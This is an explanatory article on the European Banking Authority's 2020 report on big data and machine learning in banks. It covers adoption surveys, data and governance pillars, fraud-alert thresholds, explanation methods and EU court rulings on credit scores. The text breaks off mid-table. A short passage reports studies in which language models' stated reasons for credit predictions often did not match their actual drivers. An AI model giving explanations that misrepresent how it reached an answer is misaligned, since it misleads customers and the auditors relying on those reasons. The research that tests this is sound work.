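# The European Banking Authority's 2020 Report on Big Data and Advanced Analytics

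## What is the report, and what did it find banks doing?

The *Report on Big Data and Advanced Analytics* is a 59-page study of how banks in the European Union use large datasets and machine learning. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that drafts standards and guidelines for banks and coordinates national supervisors, published it on 13 January 2020. The EBA explains the techniques to non-specialists and reports how far banks had adopted them. It also sets out four "key pillars" that a bank needs in place before relying on them, and a longer set of "elements of trust", including fairness and explainability, that a bank's models should respect.

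The EBA wrote the report especially for supervisors. In the press release, the EBA (2020) wrote that it wanted regulators and supervisors to know the technology well enough to stay neutral about it, which means judging a bank by the risks it runs and leaving the choice of software to the bank. It added that a lack of competence was becoming a challenge for both banks and authorities, and suggested training and closer contact between them as first steps.

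### Mandate and origins

The EBA had a legal duty to follow the use of big data in finance, because Article 9(2) of its 2010 founding regulation required it to monitor new and existing financial activities. The EBA counted the business of banks, financial conglomerates, investment firms, payment institutions and issuers of electronic money among these activities. The same paragraph allowed it to issue guidelines and recommendations, but it chose to issue neither on big data, which affects the report's legal weight.

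The EBA's FinTech Roadmap, a work plan on financial technology published in March 2018, led directly to the report. The roadmap's priorities for 2018 and 2019 included monitoring new trends and analysing what they meant for the soundness of banks.

The 2020 report built on an earlier inquiry by the Joint Committee of the European Supervisory Authorities, in which the EBA works with its sister agencies for insurance and securities markets. The committee issued a discussion paper on big data on 19 December 2016, took comments until 17 March 2017 and received 68. Its *Joint Committee Final Report on Big Data* (2018) covered all three industries. The EBA's 2020 report covered only banking and went further into how an institution builds and runs its models.

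### Big data, advanced analytics and machine learning

The EBA uses "big data" to mean large volumes of varied data that arrive quickly from many sources and that computers process, often in real time. Advanced analytics covers techniques that go beyond ordinary business reporting, such as estimating which borrowers will fall behind next quarter rather than listing overdue loans each month. Many of these techniques use machine learning, in which an algorithm derives a rule (the model) from past cases and the bank applies that rule to new ones.

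Fraud detection shows how this works. A bank collects past card payments, each with its amount, time, place and merchant, and labels each payment by whether it turned out to be fraudulent. The algorithm searches for the combination of features that best separates the two groups. The bank then tests the model on labelled payments that the algorithm has not seen, because a model can fit old cases perfectly and still fail on new ones. When the model is in use, it scores every incoming payment, and the bank stops or checks those that score above a threshold it has chosen. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also blocks more honest customers.

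The labels matter as much as the algorithm. If a customer never notices a theft, the payment is labelled genuine in the training data, and the model learns to let similar thefts through.

### What the evidence can show

The EBA took its adoption figures from its risk assessment questionnaire, which it sends to banks twice a year. It also reviewed the literature and talked to banks, technology providers, academics and data protection supervisors. At the time, national authorities handled day-to-day supervision of most banks, and the European Central Bank supervised the largest ones in the euro area. The EBA therefore heard about models mostly from the people who built, sold or studied them.

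The report's questionnaire and interviews are reasonable evidence of what banks believed they were doing and of what held them back, but much weaker evidence of results. Banks could answer without running their models, so their answers cannot establish how often a model was wrong or whether it treated two similar applicants alike. The questionnaire is also limited because "big data analytics" is a vague term. A bank with one modest marketing model and a bank that screens every payment by machine could both truthfully report using it.

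### Adoption in 2018 and 2019

Of the banks that answered the questionnaire, 64% were using big data analytics in 2019, up from 60% in 2018. The share running pilots fell from 11% to 6% over the same period.

The growth looks smaller when use and piloting are counted together. Banks doing either made up 71% of respondents in 2018 and 70% in 2019. This suggests that some pilots became working systems and others perhaps lapsed, with no net inflow of newcomers. About three in ten banks were neither using nor piloting the technology in either year. In a panel of 85 banks, the size of the EBA's recent surveys, a rise of four percentage points is only three or four banks, and a slight change in who answered could produce it.

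The EBA wrote in its press release that "two out of three EU credit institutions" already had big data and advanced analytics solutions in production. This goes beyond the survey, because the 64% describes only the respondents. The EU had thousands of credit institutions, most of them small and with far less money for technology than the big groups. The EBA also defined its subject in the press release as including machine learning. A hurried reader could therefore think that two thirds of Europe's banks were running machine-learning models in early 2020, when the figure is for big data analytics, a looser category.

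### Internal data, simple models and old systems

Banks told the EBA that they fed their models mainly with data they already held, such as account movements and repayment histories, and made little use of outside data.

Banks also preferred simple models to deep learning, the branch of machine learning that passes data through many layers of artificial neurons. A simple credit model adds up weighted points for income, existing debt and missed payments, so a loan officer can see which item led to a rejection. A deep network may contain millions of adjustable numbers, none of which means anything on its own. It sometimes predicts better, but it is harder to explain when a bank has to justify a refusal to a customer or the model to a supervisor.

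The main constraint was old IT. Many banks run their accounts on core systems that predate modern analytics by decades, and keep customer data in separate databases for mortgages, cards and current accounts. Before a model can use all three, someone has to extract the records, match them and put them into a common format. A bank can hire data scientists in a few months, but replacing a core banking system takes years and puts daily business at risk.

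In a box on credit scoring, which means estimating how likely a loan applicant is to repay, the EBA describes banks turning to social media and mobile phone data. This fits badly with its general finding that banks used little external data. The box may draw more on the literature review, which gives prominence to new lenders and markets outside Europe, than on the surveyed banks' answers. It is also possible that a few banks were experimenting with such data. Supervisors would have an urgent problem if banks were already scoring people by their phone habits, but would have time to write rules if banks might only do so later. Because the EBA doesn't say how many banks were involved, the general finding deserves more weight than the box.

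The EBA expected banks' use of big data and advanced analytics to change rapidly within a few years, and thought every function of a bank might benefit, through lower costs or new business.

### What the 2025 and 2026 surveys add

The EBA's surveys from autumn 2025 and spring 2026 provide no figure directly comparable to the 64%, because the questions have changed. In autumn 2025, 85 banks answered the EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2025). Its AI questions covered how many outside companies supplied systems or models for each use, why the bank had gone to them, and what made the resulting dependence hard to manage. The number of suppliers measures dependence on outside companies but is little guide to adoption, because a bank that builds all its own systems would report zero suppliers however heavily it relies on AI.

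Six months later, 85 banks answered the EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), whose "FinTech" chapter had become "Financial Technology and Artificial Intelligence Adoption". The EBA asked which AI techniques a bank applies to each use, whether a large technology company or someone else made the system, whether the bank bought it off the shelf or had it built, and where it runs. These questions come closer to measuring adoption, but they give a separate share of banks for each use, and adding those shares would count the same bank several times.

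We therefore can't tell from these two surveys whether the 64% of 2019 has become 80% or 95%. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, is even harder to compare because the 2019 survey has no separate figure for it. In 2019 the EBA asked how far a bank had got with the technology, but by 2026 it was asking who had made the technology and whose computers it ran on, which suggests that the EBA's interest had shifted.

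The samples differ as well. The United Kingdom was still a member state when banks answered in 2018 and 2019, and the 2026 list contains no British parent bank. That list also includes both parent companies and their subsidiaries. Austria's Erste Group appears with its Czech, Slovak and Romanian banks, so one group can account for four of the 85 answers. If all four use a fraud system that the parent developed, the survey counts the parent's decision to use it four times.

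The EBA announced a later round, from autumn 2026, in *EU/EEA banks continue to display resilience amid sovereign debt pressures* (2026), whose opening summary emphasises sovereign debt, links between financial firms and operational threats, and does not mention how many banks use AI. In November 2026, Weistroffer (2026) of the European Central Bank considered how AI could affect the stability of the whole financial system in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. This is a broader subject than that of the 2020 report, which dealt with what each bank should have in place.

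Recent evidence on old IT is firmer. The EBA's *Risk Assessment Report* (2026) combines banks' accounts, their funding plans and the spring survey. In it, 72% of banks name core banking and payment systems as a major source of technology spending. Technology made up 32.1% of banks' non-staff administrative expenses in 2025, up from 31.2% a year earlier. The EBA attributes part of the cost to maintaining legacy infrastructure, and expects ageing systems to need more money, if anything. But some of the spending on core systems may be for replacements, so it doesn't prove that those systems obstruct analytics.

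The same figures give some indication of the savings that the EBA said were possible in 2020. Banks plan to cut staff costs by an amount equal to 0.23% of their equity in 2027 and a further 0.36% in 2028, and the EBA finds this plausible, partly because of automation. It is much more doubtful that their other administrative expenses will fall as they project, because AI, quantum computing and cyber threats all require new investment. If the EBA is right, higher technology spending will offset some of what banks save on staff through automation.

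Old systems have also become riskier for banks to keep. The EBA's 2020 report was about models that banks chose to run, but by June 2026 the EBA was also warning that attackers can use the most capable language models to find and exploit software flaws faster than banks are used to repairing them. It wants banks to patch sooner and adopt AI-powered security testing, and it fears that smaller banks will fall behind.

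### Legal status

The EBA was inconsistent about how seriously banks had to take the report in 2020. It states in the report that it makes no policy recommendations and sets no supervisory expectations, but it writes in the conclusion that adherence to the elements of trust "is expected". A supervisory expectation is a statement of what a supervisor will look for in a bank. It is weaker than law, but a bank that ignores one will face questions at its next inspection.

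Readers can take the disclaimer literally, because it is specific and evidently deliberate. A loose verb in a conclusion is a poor reason to set it aside. The EBA's legal powers also support this reading. When the EBA wanted to steer banks' conduct, it could issue guidelines under Article 16 of its founding regulation, which provided for public consultation where appropriate and required national authorities to comply or explain why they did not. A monitoring report went through neither process. In *EBA publishes new FinTech Report on big data and advanced analytics*, the law firm CMS likewise presented the report as the EBA's observations on current uses.

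The EBA's language about the report supports treating it as an informal expectation. Its press release said that the elements of trust "need to be properly and sufficiently addressed" and that "additional efforts are needed" to build them into banks' systems. It also mentioned stricter "requirements" on explainability where a model could harm customers or disrupt the business. The EBA intended the report partly for national supervisors, and an inspector who has read a list of properties that a sound model should have will probably ask about them, despite the disclaimer.

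Legally, the disclaimer prevails, so no authority could have penalised a bank merely for departing from the report. A cautious compliance officer would still, sensibly, have treated the list as a guide to what the next inspection would cover. The EBA could have avoided this confusion. It wrote "is expected" without stating who expected it or what would follow if a bank fell short, so a bank could not tell whether the sentence was a description of good practice or a warning.

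## What do the four pillars require of a bank?

The four pillars are data management, technological infrastructure, organisation and governance, and analytics methodology. One example in the EBA's 2020 report, a system that flags suspicious payments, needs all four. A model scores each payment, the bank quarantines suspicious ones, and an officer checks them by hand.

Banks still work in roughly this way. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that ten of the 13 banks that described their systems to the European Central Bank (ECB) used AI to detect fraud. Their models raised alerts in real time, which fraud investigators followed up. The banks were reporting on themselves, and Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI’s impact on banking* against generalising from so small a sample. The workshops are still a useful check on how far banks now follow the pillars.

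### Data management

The internal data for a payment model include amounts, times, payees and the devices customers use to log in. The bank can add external data, such as a purchased list of internet addresses that criminals have used. Structured data, such as currency codes, sit in fixed fields, and a model can use them almost immediately. Unstructured data include the message a customer types with a transfer and the recording of a call to the bank, and the bank has to convert these into numbers first.

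According to CMS, the EBA wants banks to check external data for redundancy, inconsistency and gaps before using them. The EBA also reminds banks that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to training a model as well as running it.

Annex I of the 2020 report lists four tests of data quality. Accuracy and integrity mean that a record matches what happened and that nobody has corrupted it since. If a card terminal transmits the address of the merchant's head office, a customer shopping in Naples will appear to the model to be in Dublin. Timeliness matters because a report of a stolen card is of little use to the model if it arrives the next morning.

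Data are inconsistent when two systems record the same thing differently. If the card system stores times in UTC and the current-account system stores local time, a customer who pays by card and then makes a transfer may seem to have done both at once, or in the wrong order. Data are incomplete when values or whole cases are missing. If an old version of the bank's app never recorded the device, the model may learn to treat everyone with an old phone as suspicious.

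The EBA sets no pass mark for any of these tests. A bank can set its own, such as allowing no more than one payment in 200 to lack a merchant code, and an auditor can then check the data against it. Wrong labels, which are a failure of accuracy, are harder to check because the bank can't count the thefts that nobody noticed.

Data management was among the banks' weaker areas in the 2025 workshops. Only a few told the ECB that they were applying data management standards effectively and adapting them to AI models.

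### Technological infrastructure

The EBA describes the second pillar using three layers taken from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The infrastructure layer consists of networks, computers and storage. The data platform layer organises the bank's data in databases and file systems. The processing layer is the software that does the calculations, either in large batches or on each item as it arrives. A payment system needs both kinds of processing, because the bank can train a model overnight but has to score a payment while the customer waits.

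Data travel through these layers from a data lake, a large store that keeps records in their original form, to the model and then to the user. Engineers extract past payments from the lake, clean them and train the model on them. The finished model sends its scores to the fraud officer's screen. Errors can arise between the lake and the live system. If the training data count a customer's payments over the past hour exactly, but the live system updates that count only every ten minutes, the model will miss a quick burst of thefts that it caught in training.

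The EBA also warned that connecting machine learning to old systems creates risks for data security, the control of software changes and the bank's ability to keep running when something breaks.

Instant payments have since made the EBA's quarantine design harder to apply. The European Parliament, in *Ensuring euro money transfers arrive within ten seconds*, announced rules to make transfers reach the recipient's account almost at once. Since 9 October 2025, most payment providers have had to offer sending such transfers within the euro area, according to the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). In the countries with full data, the number of instant transfers rose by 98% between early 2022 and late 2024, and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%.

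An officer can investigate an ordinary transfer that waits an hour, but nobody can investigate an instant payment in ten seconds. The software has to make the decision, and the officer can only review it afterwards. All the banks in the 2025 workshops kept people involved in fraud detection, but in some cases only for later oversight, such as when a customer complained.

### Organisation and governance

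The EBA wants a bank's board to understand how the bank uses these models and what can go wrong, and it wants clear roles below the board. Senior managers should be able to understand their specialists' explanations. For the payment model, this means that a specific person is responsible for its results and can order staff to switch it off.

A bank can switch off its payment model only if it has something to put in its place. The EBA therefore asks for contingency plans in case a system malfunctions. A fallback for the payment model might be a short list of fixed rules, such as holding any transfer above €5,000 to a new payee, with extra officers on call to handle the alerts. In 2025 the ECB found that few of the banks had explicit fallback procedures for AI failures, and most relied on their general controls for model risk. Those controls may be adequate for a model that produces a monthly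 forecast, but a payment model can fail on a Saturday and leave thousands of customers unable to pay.

Training should reach all three "lines of defence": the business units that run the model, risk control and internal audit. If only the data scientists in the business units understand the model, risk control and internal audit have to rely on what the data scientists tell them. Singh and colleagues found that banks were working on this in 2025 but that risk control and internal audit might need further development. About half the banks had set up dedicated AI policies or committees, and the ECB noted that nobody had yet measured how effective the new arrangements were.

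A bank remains responsible for a model it buys from another company. The EBA referred banks to its outsourcing guidelines and warned of loss of control, difficulty in changing supplier, and many banks depending on the same few firms. It also wanted banks to be able to validate a model's results without relying too heavily on the company that sold it.

Supplier models are attractive for fraud detection because a company that serves 50 banks can recognise a criminal's account from a theft at one of them and warn the other 49. A bank may never see the data behind the warning, but it can test the model without access to the supplier's code, by running its own labelled payments through the model and counting how many frauds it catches.

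For IT services, the rule on responsibility is now binding law. Under Article 28 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's regulation on IT risk in finance, financial firms "shall, at all times, remain fully responsible" for their legal obligations, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 28 DORA*. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, has confirmed that firms cannot delegate their obligations under the act. It also points to a provision barring other contracts from impeding or limiting audit and access rights.

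Seven of the ten banks with fraud models in the 2025 workshops had developed them in-house, and two used a partner's. Two banks had not assessed how far their fraud detection depended on outside providers. Even banks that built their own models often depended on outside providers, because they ran the models on a cloud company's computers.

### Analytics methodology

The EBA divides the work on a model into four phases: data collection, data preparation, analytics and operations.

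During collection, the bank should leave out payments from the most recent weeks, because customers may not yet have noticed and reported the thefts among them. To prepare the data, the bank first removes duplicates and converts amounts to one currency. It then does feature engineering, which means calculating quantities that help the model tell fraudulent payments from genuine ones. A payment of €900 is unremarkable on its own, but suspicious if it is 30 times the customer's usual amount and goes to a new payee. The EBA wants the bank to document these transformations.

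Target leakage can arise at this point, when a feature contains information that the bank obtained only after the event it wants to predict. Suppose the training data include a field showing whether the card is blocked. Banks block cards after a fraud, so the model learns that blocked cards mean fraud and scores almost perfectly. It fails on live payments because the card isn't blocked yet. Testing on other old payments won't expose the problem, since those records also show blocks made after the fraud. The bank has to reconstruct each feature as it stood at the moment of payment.

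The banks in the ECB's workshops often trained models with gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors in the earlier ones. Singh and colleagues report that banks also used neural networks, mainly to detect fraud.

A flexible model can overfit, meaning it learns accidents of the training data as if they were rules. If the only three frauds in a small town happened on Tuesdays, an overfitted model will rate the town's Tuesday payments as riskier. Data scientists help control this by tuning settings such as the number and depth of the trees, since deeper trees can memorise more detail.

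They then validate the versions by comparing them on payments not used in training. The best of 50 versions will have scored highest partly by luck, so its validation score overstates its performance. The bank therefore keeps a separate set of payments for a final test. It makes sense to split the payments by date, for instance training on January to September, validating on October and testing on November, because in real use the model always has to detect fraud that is newer than its training data.

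In operation, the new model first runs beside the old system. It scores live payments while the old system still makes the decisions, and staff compare the two. Once the new model takes over, its decisions affect its future training data, because the bank never learns whether a refused payment was fraudulent unless someone investigates.

The bank then has to monitor the model, because criminals change their methods. The EBA and ECB found that criminals manipulated the customer into making the payment in 55% of fraudulent credit transfers in 2023 and 71% in 2024. These customers use their own phones and enter the right passwords, so a model that had learnt to look for unfamiliar devices would have become less useful within a year, even if its code had no faults.

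As a remedy, the bank should retrain the model on newer payments and repeat the validation and testing each time. None of the banks in the 2025 workshops let a model keep learning by itself after deployment. Singh and colleagues explain that this keeps models stable and auditable, but a model also stays out of date until staff retrain it.

### Choosing the alert threshold

Even with a well-built model, the bank still has to choose when to raise an alert. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. Recall is the share of frauds the system catches, and precision is the share of alerts that are actually fraud.

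| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 80 | 60 |
| Frauds missed | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms | 400 | 90 |
| Total alerts | 480 | 150 |
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| Precision | about 17% | 40% |

Overall accuracy does not help in choosing between the two thresholds. The low threshold classifies 95.8% of payments correctly and the high one 98.7%, but a system that never raised an alert would be correct for 99%.

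The amount of money involved is a better guide to choosing a threshold. The low threshold catches 20 more frauds but also raises 330 more alerts. The EBA and ECB put the average fraudulent card payment in 2024 at €76 and the average fraudulent credit transfer at €2,155. If all the payments in the example were card payments, the low threshold would prevent another €1,520 of fraud, or less than €5 for each extra alert. If they were all credit transfers, it would prevent another €43,100, or about €131 for each extra alert. If an alert costs €30 in staff time and customer annoyance, the low threshold is worth choosing for transfers but not for cards.

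The answer changes again if the bank counts only its own losses. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, against 38% for cards. On that basis, the bank would save at most about €20 per extra alert on transfers, which is less than the €30 cost. It would choose the high threshold even though its customers would be much better off with the low one. This estimate is rough, but it shows why a bank shouldn't leave the choice of threshold to its data scientists. They can calculate the effects of each setting, but someone responsible for customers and budgets has to decide whose losses count, and should record the reason.

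In October 2026 the Court of Justice ruled in *Payment services* (2026) that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment immediately, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. The case concerned a Polish customer who lost about €700 after entering her login details on a fake bank website. The bank can try to recover the money later, but it has to prove the negligence. The ruling makes missing this kind of fraud more expensive for banks that used to refuse such claims. It deals with unauthorised payments, so it may help less when a criminal persuades customers to make the transfer themselves.

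Real fraud is also much rarer than in the example. In 2024, about 17.06 million of 111.05 billion card payments were fraudulent, or 0.015%. If the invented model kept the same recall and false alarm rate, then among a million such payments the low threshold would catch 123 of 154 frauds and raise about 40,400 false alarms. Only one alert in 330 would be right, or one in 100 with the high threshold. The official figure covers only frauds that went through, so attempts are more common, but a working system clearly needs a far lower false alarm rate than the invented model has. The bank can also set different thresholds for different channels, since fraud was 22 times as frequent in remote card payments as in those made in person.

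Banks in the 2025 workshops reported that AI had reduced their fraud losses and false alarms. But Singh and colleagues note that banks still found it hard to put a financial figure on the benefits. A bank that can't estimate that figure will also struggle to justify its threshold.

### Advice that an auditor could check

The methodology pillar is the most useful to an auditor, who can ask for the test data, confirm that they were not used in training, and trace each feature back to information available at the time of payment. An auditor can just as easily check whether the bank has a fallback plan and has rehearsed it, and can also check a supplier's contract for access rights.

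Other advice is too loose to check a bank against. The EBA suggests that a bank could protect its data through an information security strategy, or by creating dedicated roles and a management framework. Because this is only a suggestion, a bank that did neither would not have breached it. The EBA also calls some things "success factors", which means that they help, but it doesn't say how much of them is enough. Nor does it say what counts as an "adequate" understanding for a board. The three NIST layers describe both well-run and badly run data systems, so they don't set a standard either.

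Some of this caution was reasonable. The report was non-binding and addressed institutions of very different sizes, and a detailed rule about quarantining payments would have become outdated once transfers took ten seconds. But the EBA could still have given specific advice without making it compulsory. It could have suggested that banks record, for every model in use, the current threshold, who approved it and how many false alarms the bank expected, which even a small bank could do in a spreadsheet.

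Legislation may soon make some of these records more important. Under the draft Payment Services Regulation, a card issuer that cannot show the customer that its fraud monitoring ran would have to refund the payment (Berryman, 2026, *The monitoring you have to prove*). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The EU's AI Act will probably have less effect on this system, since the banks in the workshops thought it unlikely that fraud detection would count as high-risk in most cases.

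The report's technical annex wrongly expands the abbreviation DQN as "double Q-learning". It stands for deep Q-network. In Q-learning, a program learns by trial and error how good each possible action is in a given situation. A deep Q-network uses a neural network to estimate those values, while double Q-learning uses two sets of estimates to correct a tendency to rate actions too highly. The error doesn't affect a payment model trained on labelled examples, which uses neither technique. It is still awkward in a report meant to teach supervisors the vocabulary, because those who rely on the annex to learn these terms are the least likely to notice it.

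## What do the elements of trust mean, and can they be tested?

The EBA lists eight elements of trust in the executive summary of its 2020 report. Three have paired headings: explainability and interpretability, traceability and auditability, and fairness and avoidance of bias. The other five are ethics, security, consumer protection, data quality and data protection. They apply across the four pillars. To explain a refused loan, for instance, a bank needs documented data, a suitable algorithm and staff who can give the customer the reasons.

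Some elements are much easier to test than others. A bank can test data quality largely by counting errors and gaps. To test security, it can hire specialists to attack its model, perhaps by altering an application slightly until the model accepts it. Data protection and consumer protection are mostly legal questions. Ethics is so general that a model could hardly fail on ethics alone, and most of what an inspector could check under it also falls under fairness. Explainability, fairness and traceability raise the problems most specific to machine learning, and a bank can test each of these three elements at least in part.

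### Two senses of explainability

The EBA calls a model interpretable if a person can directly understand how it works internally. "Explainable" is broader and also covers a black box if the bank can justify its outputs by naming the main factors behind them. An explanation can therefore describe how the model reached a result or give the grounds for that result. A simple points-based credit score allows both kinds of explanation, while a model made of 2,000 small decision trees allows only the second, and that requires an extra technique.

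*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), which the Bank for International Settlements published as its authors' own views, draws much the same distinction as the EBA but notes that NIST uses the two words the other way round. It also treats explainability as a matter of degree, so a supervisor may conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent".

The EBA describes several techniques for explaining a black box. Feature importance ranks the inputs by how much the model relies on them. One way to measure this is to shuffle one input, such as income, among all applicants and see how much worse the predictions become. The ranking helps validate the whole model, but it doesn't explain why a particular applicant was refused.

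A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that the bank trains to imitate the complicated one. Staff can read the tree, but if the two models agree on 92% of applications, the tree explains the other 8% wrongly, and it may reach some of the matching answers for different reasons.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a model's decision about a single applicant using a surrogate, a simple formula that approximates the model for similar applications. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model, and fits the formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. Because LIME generates the copies at random, a second run can produce different reasons for the same decision.

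Contrastive, or counterfactual, explanations describe what would have had to be different for the result to change. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. SHAP is a widely used method for estimating these values.

### A refused loan explained in two ways

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model predicts these risks of default:

| Applicant | Predicted risk |
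|---|---|
| Typical applicant | 10% |
| Missed payments only | 18% |
| Short account history only | 14% |
| Both | 30% |

An applicant with both problems has a risk 20 percentage points above the typical applicant's. To find the Shapley shares, we add the two problems in each possible order and average the increase in risk from each problem. The missed payments raise the risk from 10% to 18% if they come first, which is 8 points, and from 14% to 30% if they come second, which is 16 points, so their average is 12. The short history adds 4 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its average is 8. The two shares add up to the full 20 points.

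Suppose the bank refuses loans at a risk of 15% or more. Without the missed payments, the applicant's risk would be 14% and the bank would lend. With a longer history but the same missed payments, the risk would be 18% and the bank would still refuse. The contrastive explanation is therefore that the missed payments alone made the difference between refusal and approval.

The applicant could not have worked this out from the Shapley shares. If she subtracted the 12 points for missed payments from her 30% risk, she would get 18% and conclude that clearing them would not help enough. Clearing them would actually lower her risk by 16 points, to 14%, because the two problems together add 8 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley calculation assigns half of those 8 points to each problem, although clearing the missed payments would remove all 8.

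The threshold affects the contrastive explanation but not the Shapley values. If the bank refused at 12%, the applicant would have to fix both problems, but her Shapley shares would still be 12 and 8. Those shares show what raised her risk above a typical applicant's, while the contrastive explanation shows what would have got her the loan. The EBA treats Shapley values as a way of producing contrastive explanations, which is defensible only in the sense that they compare the applicant with a baseline. A refused customer usually wants a comparison with an accepted application, and to provide that, the bank has to run altered applications through the model.

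The way a joint effect is divided also matters in practice. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) applies several methods to a public German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants. In one case, four changes turned an uncreditworthy applicant into a creditworthy one. Credit history received 27% of the improvement when joint effects were split equally, but only 14% under a method that followed the changes in small steps. Because the percentages differed for the same model and applicant, a bank that quotes them should record which method it used.

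An auditor can test a contrastive explanation by making the stated change and running the model again. For a surrogate, the auditor can measure how often it agrees with the original model. For LIME, the auditor can check whether the main reasons stay the same over 20 runs. Shapley shares are harder to check, because they can add up to the right total without dividing it sensibly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

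### The customer's right to an explanation

The EBA stated in 2020 that customers have a right to an explanation, but the GDPR was less clear. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the regulation explicitly mentions explanation only in recital 71, in its preamble. The binding text refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and scholars disagreed over whether this meant a full right to explanation or a much narrower right to be informed.

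The Court of Justice has since settled much of this. Its first ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks and other firms. In *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court announced that a score is an automated decision if clients such as banks give it a determining role in granting credit. The GDPR prohibits such decisions, with some exceptions. The ruling closed a gap in which banks could disclaim responsibility for the score and SCHUFA for the refusal of the loan.

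The second case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to Langenbucher and Bauer's *Explaining Credit Scores*, when the customer asked about her score, Dun & Bradstreet gave her one that indicated excellent credit. It refused to give further details, which it said were trade secrets.

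The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that let her understand and challenge the decision. According to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe which of her data it used and how, and handing over an algorithm is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. This confirms the EBA's statement for automated decisions. The ruling may not cover a refusal in which a loan officer really weighed the score against other evidence.

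The Court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is a contrastive explanation. German courts have asked for something closer to Shapley shares. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which had referred the SCHUFA case, ruled on 19 November 2025 that SCHUFA must explain the specific factors and weighting behind one consumer's score of 85.96%. Another German judgment (Gesetze Bayern, 2025) also requires an explanation of which inputs affect a score, how, and with what weight. A lender in Germany would be wise to prepare both kinds of explanation.

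Langenbucher and Bauer see a danger in the Court's preference for contrastive explanations, because the company that made the decision also chooses which contrast to present. In the invented loan case, the bank could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have succeeded with no missed payments and a longer history. She might then wait years for her history to lengthen, although having no missed payments would have been enough. Langenbucher and Bauer propose that a neutral body, probably a public one, should have access to the model and produce standard explanations. This seems a better safeguard than relying on customers, who can't detect a selective answer without access to the model.

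SCHUFA has responded by simplifying the score. PwC Legal reports that the new version uses only 12 factors, including the consumer's age and the number of recent credit enquiries, and that SCHUFA designed it to be explainable. From November 2026, section 37a of Germany's data protection act gives scoring its first comprehensive legal basis, according to the consumer federation vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026).

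### Explanation techniques and language models

The EBA had ordinary prediction models in mind in 2020. The same techniques are harder to apply to a large language model, partly because of the computation required. An exact Shapley calculation for 21 inputs involves about 2.1 million combinations. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) used a shortcut that needed about 440 runs of the model per applicant. A set of decision trees can complete that many runs almost instantly, but a language model has to process a new prompt for each one.

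Pérez-Cruz and colleagues caution that the reasoning a language model writes out when asked to explain its answer may look human without reflecting how it reached that answer. AlMarri and colleagues tested this on data about bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring professional licences. They asked four language models whether each input would push the prediction up, push it down or make little difference, and compared the answers with SHAP estimates of each input's actual effect. Guessing would have matched the estimates a third of the time. The best model matched them for 57% of inputs on average, and the worst for 29%.

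These were small models, with three to nine billion parameters, and much stronger ones are now available. The researchers also asked about each input in general, not about its role in a particular decision, and their SHAP values were estimates. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how well the best current models would do, but it is still a good reason for a bank to test a model's stated reasons before passing them on to customers. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) also found frequent mismatches, but it used the same public loan data, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

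A bank might instead keep its ordinary credit model and use a language model only to write the explanation. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) reports that language models showed limited agreement with SHAP when they ranked the reasons from the borrower's details alone. They could name plausible credit risks that had played little part in the decision. Even good agreement with SHAP would not make an explanation legally sufficient. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that fluent writing makes an unfounded reason more persuasive. An auditor could check every sentence of a fixed template that the bank fills in from tested results, though it would read less smoothly.

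Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could allow a complex model that falls short on explainability if it performs clearly better than simpler ones, the shortfall is limited and the bank adds safeguards, such as frequent stability tests and an automatic cut-off. This is reasonable for detecting fraud, where a better model protects customers. It is harder to accept for refusing loans, because better average predictions don't help an applicant challenge a mistake about her own account.

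### Fairness and freedom from bias

Bias can enter a loan model in several ways. The EBA points to training data that do not represent the population, as when a bank has lent mostly to men and its data include few women who repaid. Prejudice can also enter through the labels, because a model trained on loan officers' past decisions instead of on repayments will copy the officers' preferences. Deleting a sensitive column such as ethnicity may not help, since a postcode can reveal much of the same information.

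The remedies for bias depend on its cause. A bank can collect more data on an underrepresented group, replace suspect labels, remove inputs that stand in for a protected characteristic, and compare results between groups.

The EBA writes that a fair model "should be free from bias", but also says that discrimination can exist without bias. If both statements are true, freedom from bias is not enough to make a model fair. Suppose a bank favours applicants with five years of unbroken employment, and this predicts repayment equally well for women and men. The data are representative and the predictions are accurate, but the rule still excludes more women because more of them have taken time off to raise children. A statistical test cannot decide whether this is unlawful, because that depends on how well the bank can justify the rule.

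Equal representation is not enough either, as another invented example shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Good payers | 800 | 600 |
| Good payers approved | 680 | 450 |
| Approval rate among good payers | 85% | 75% |

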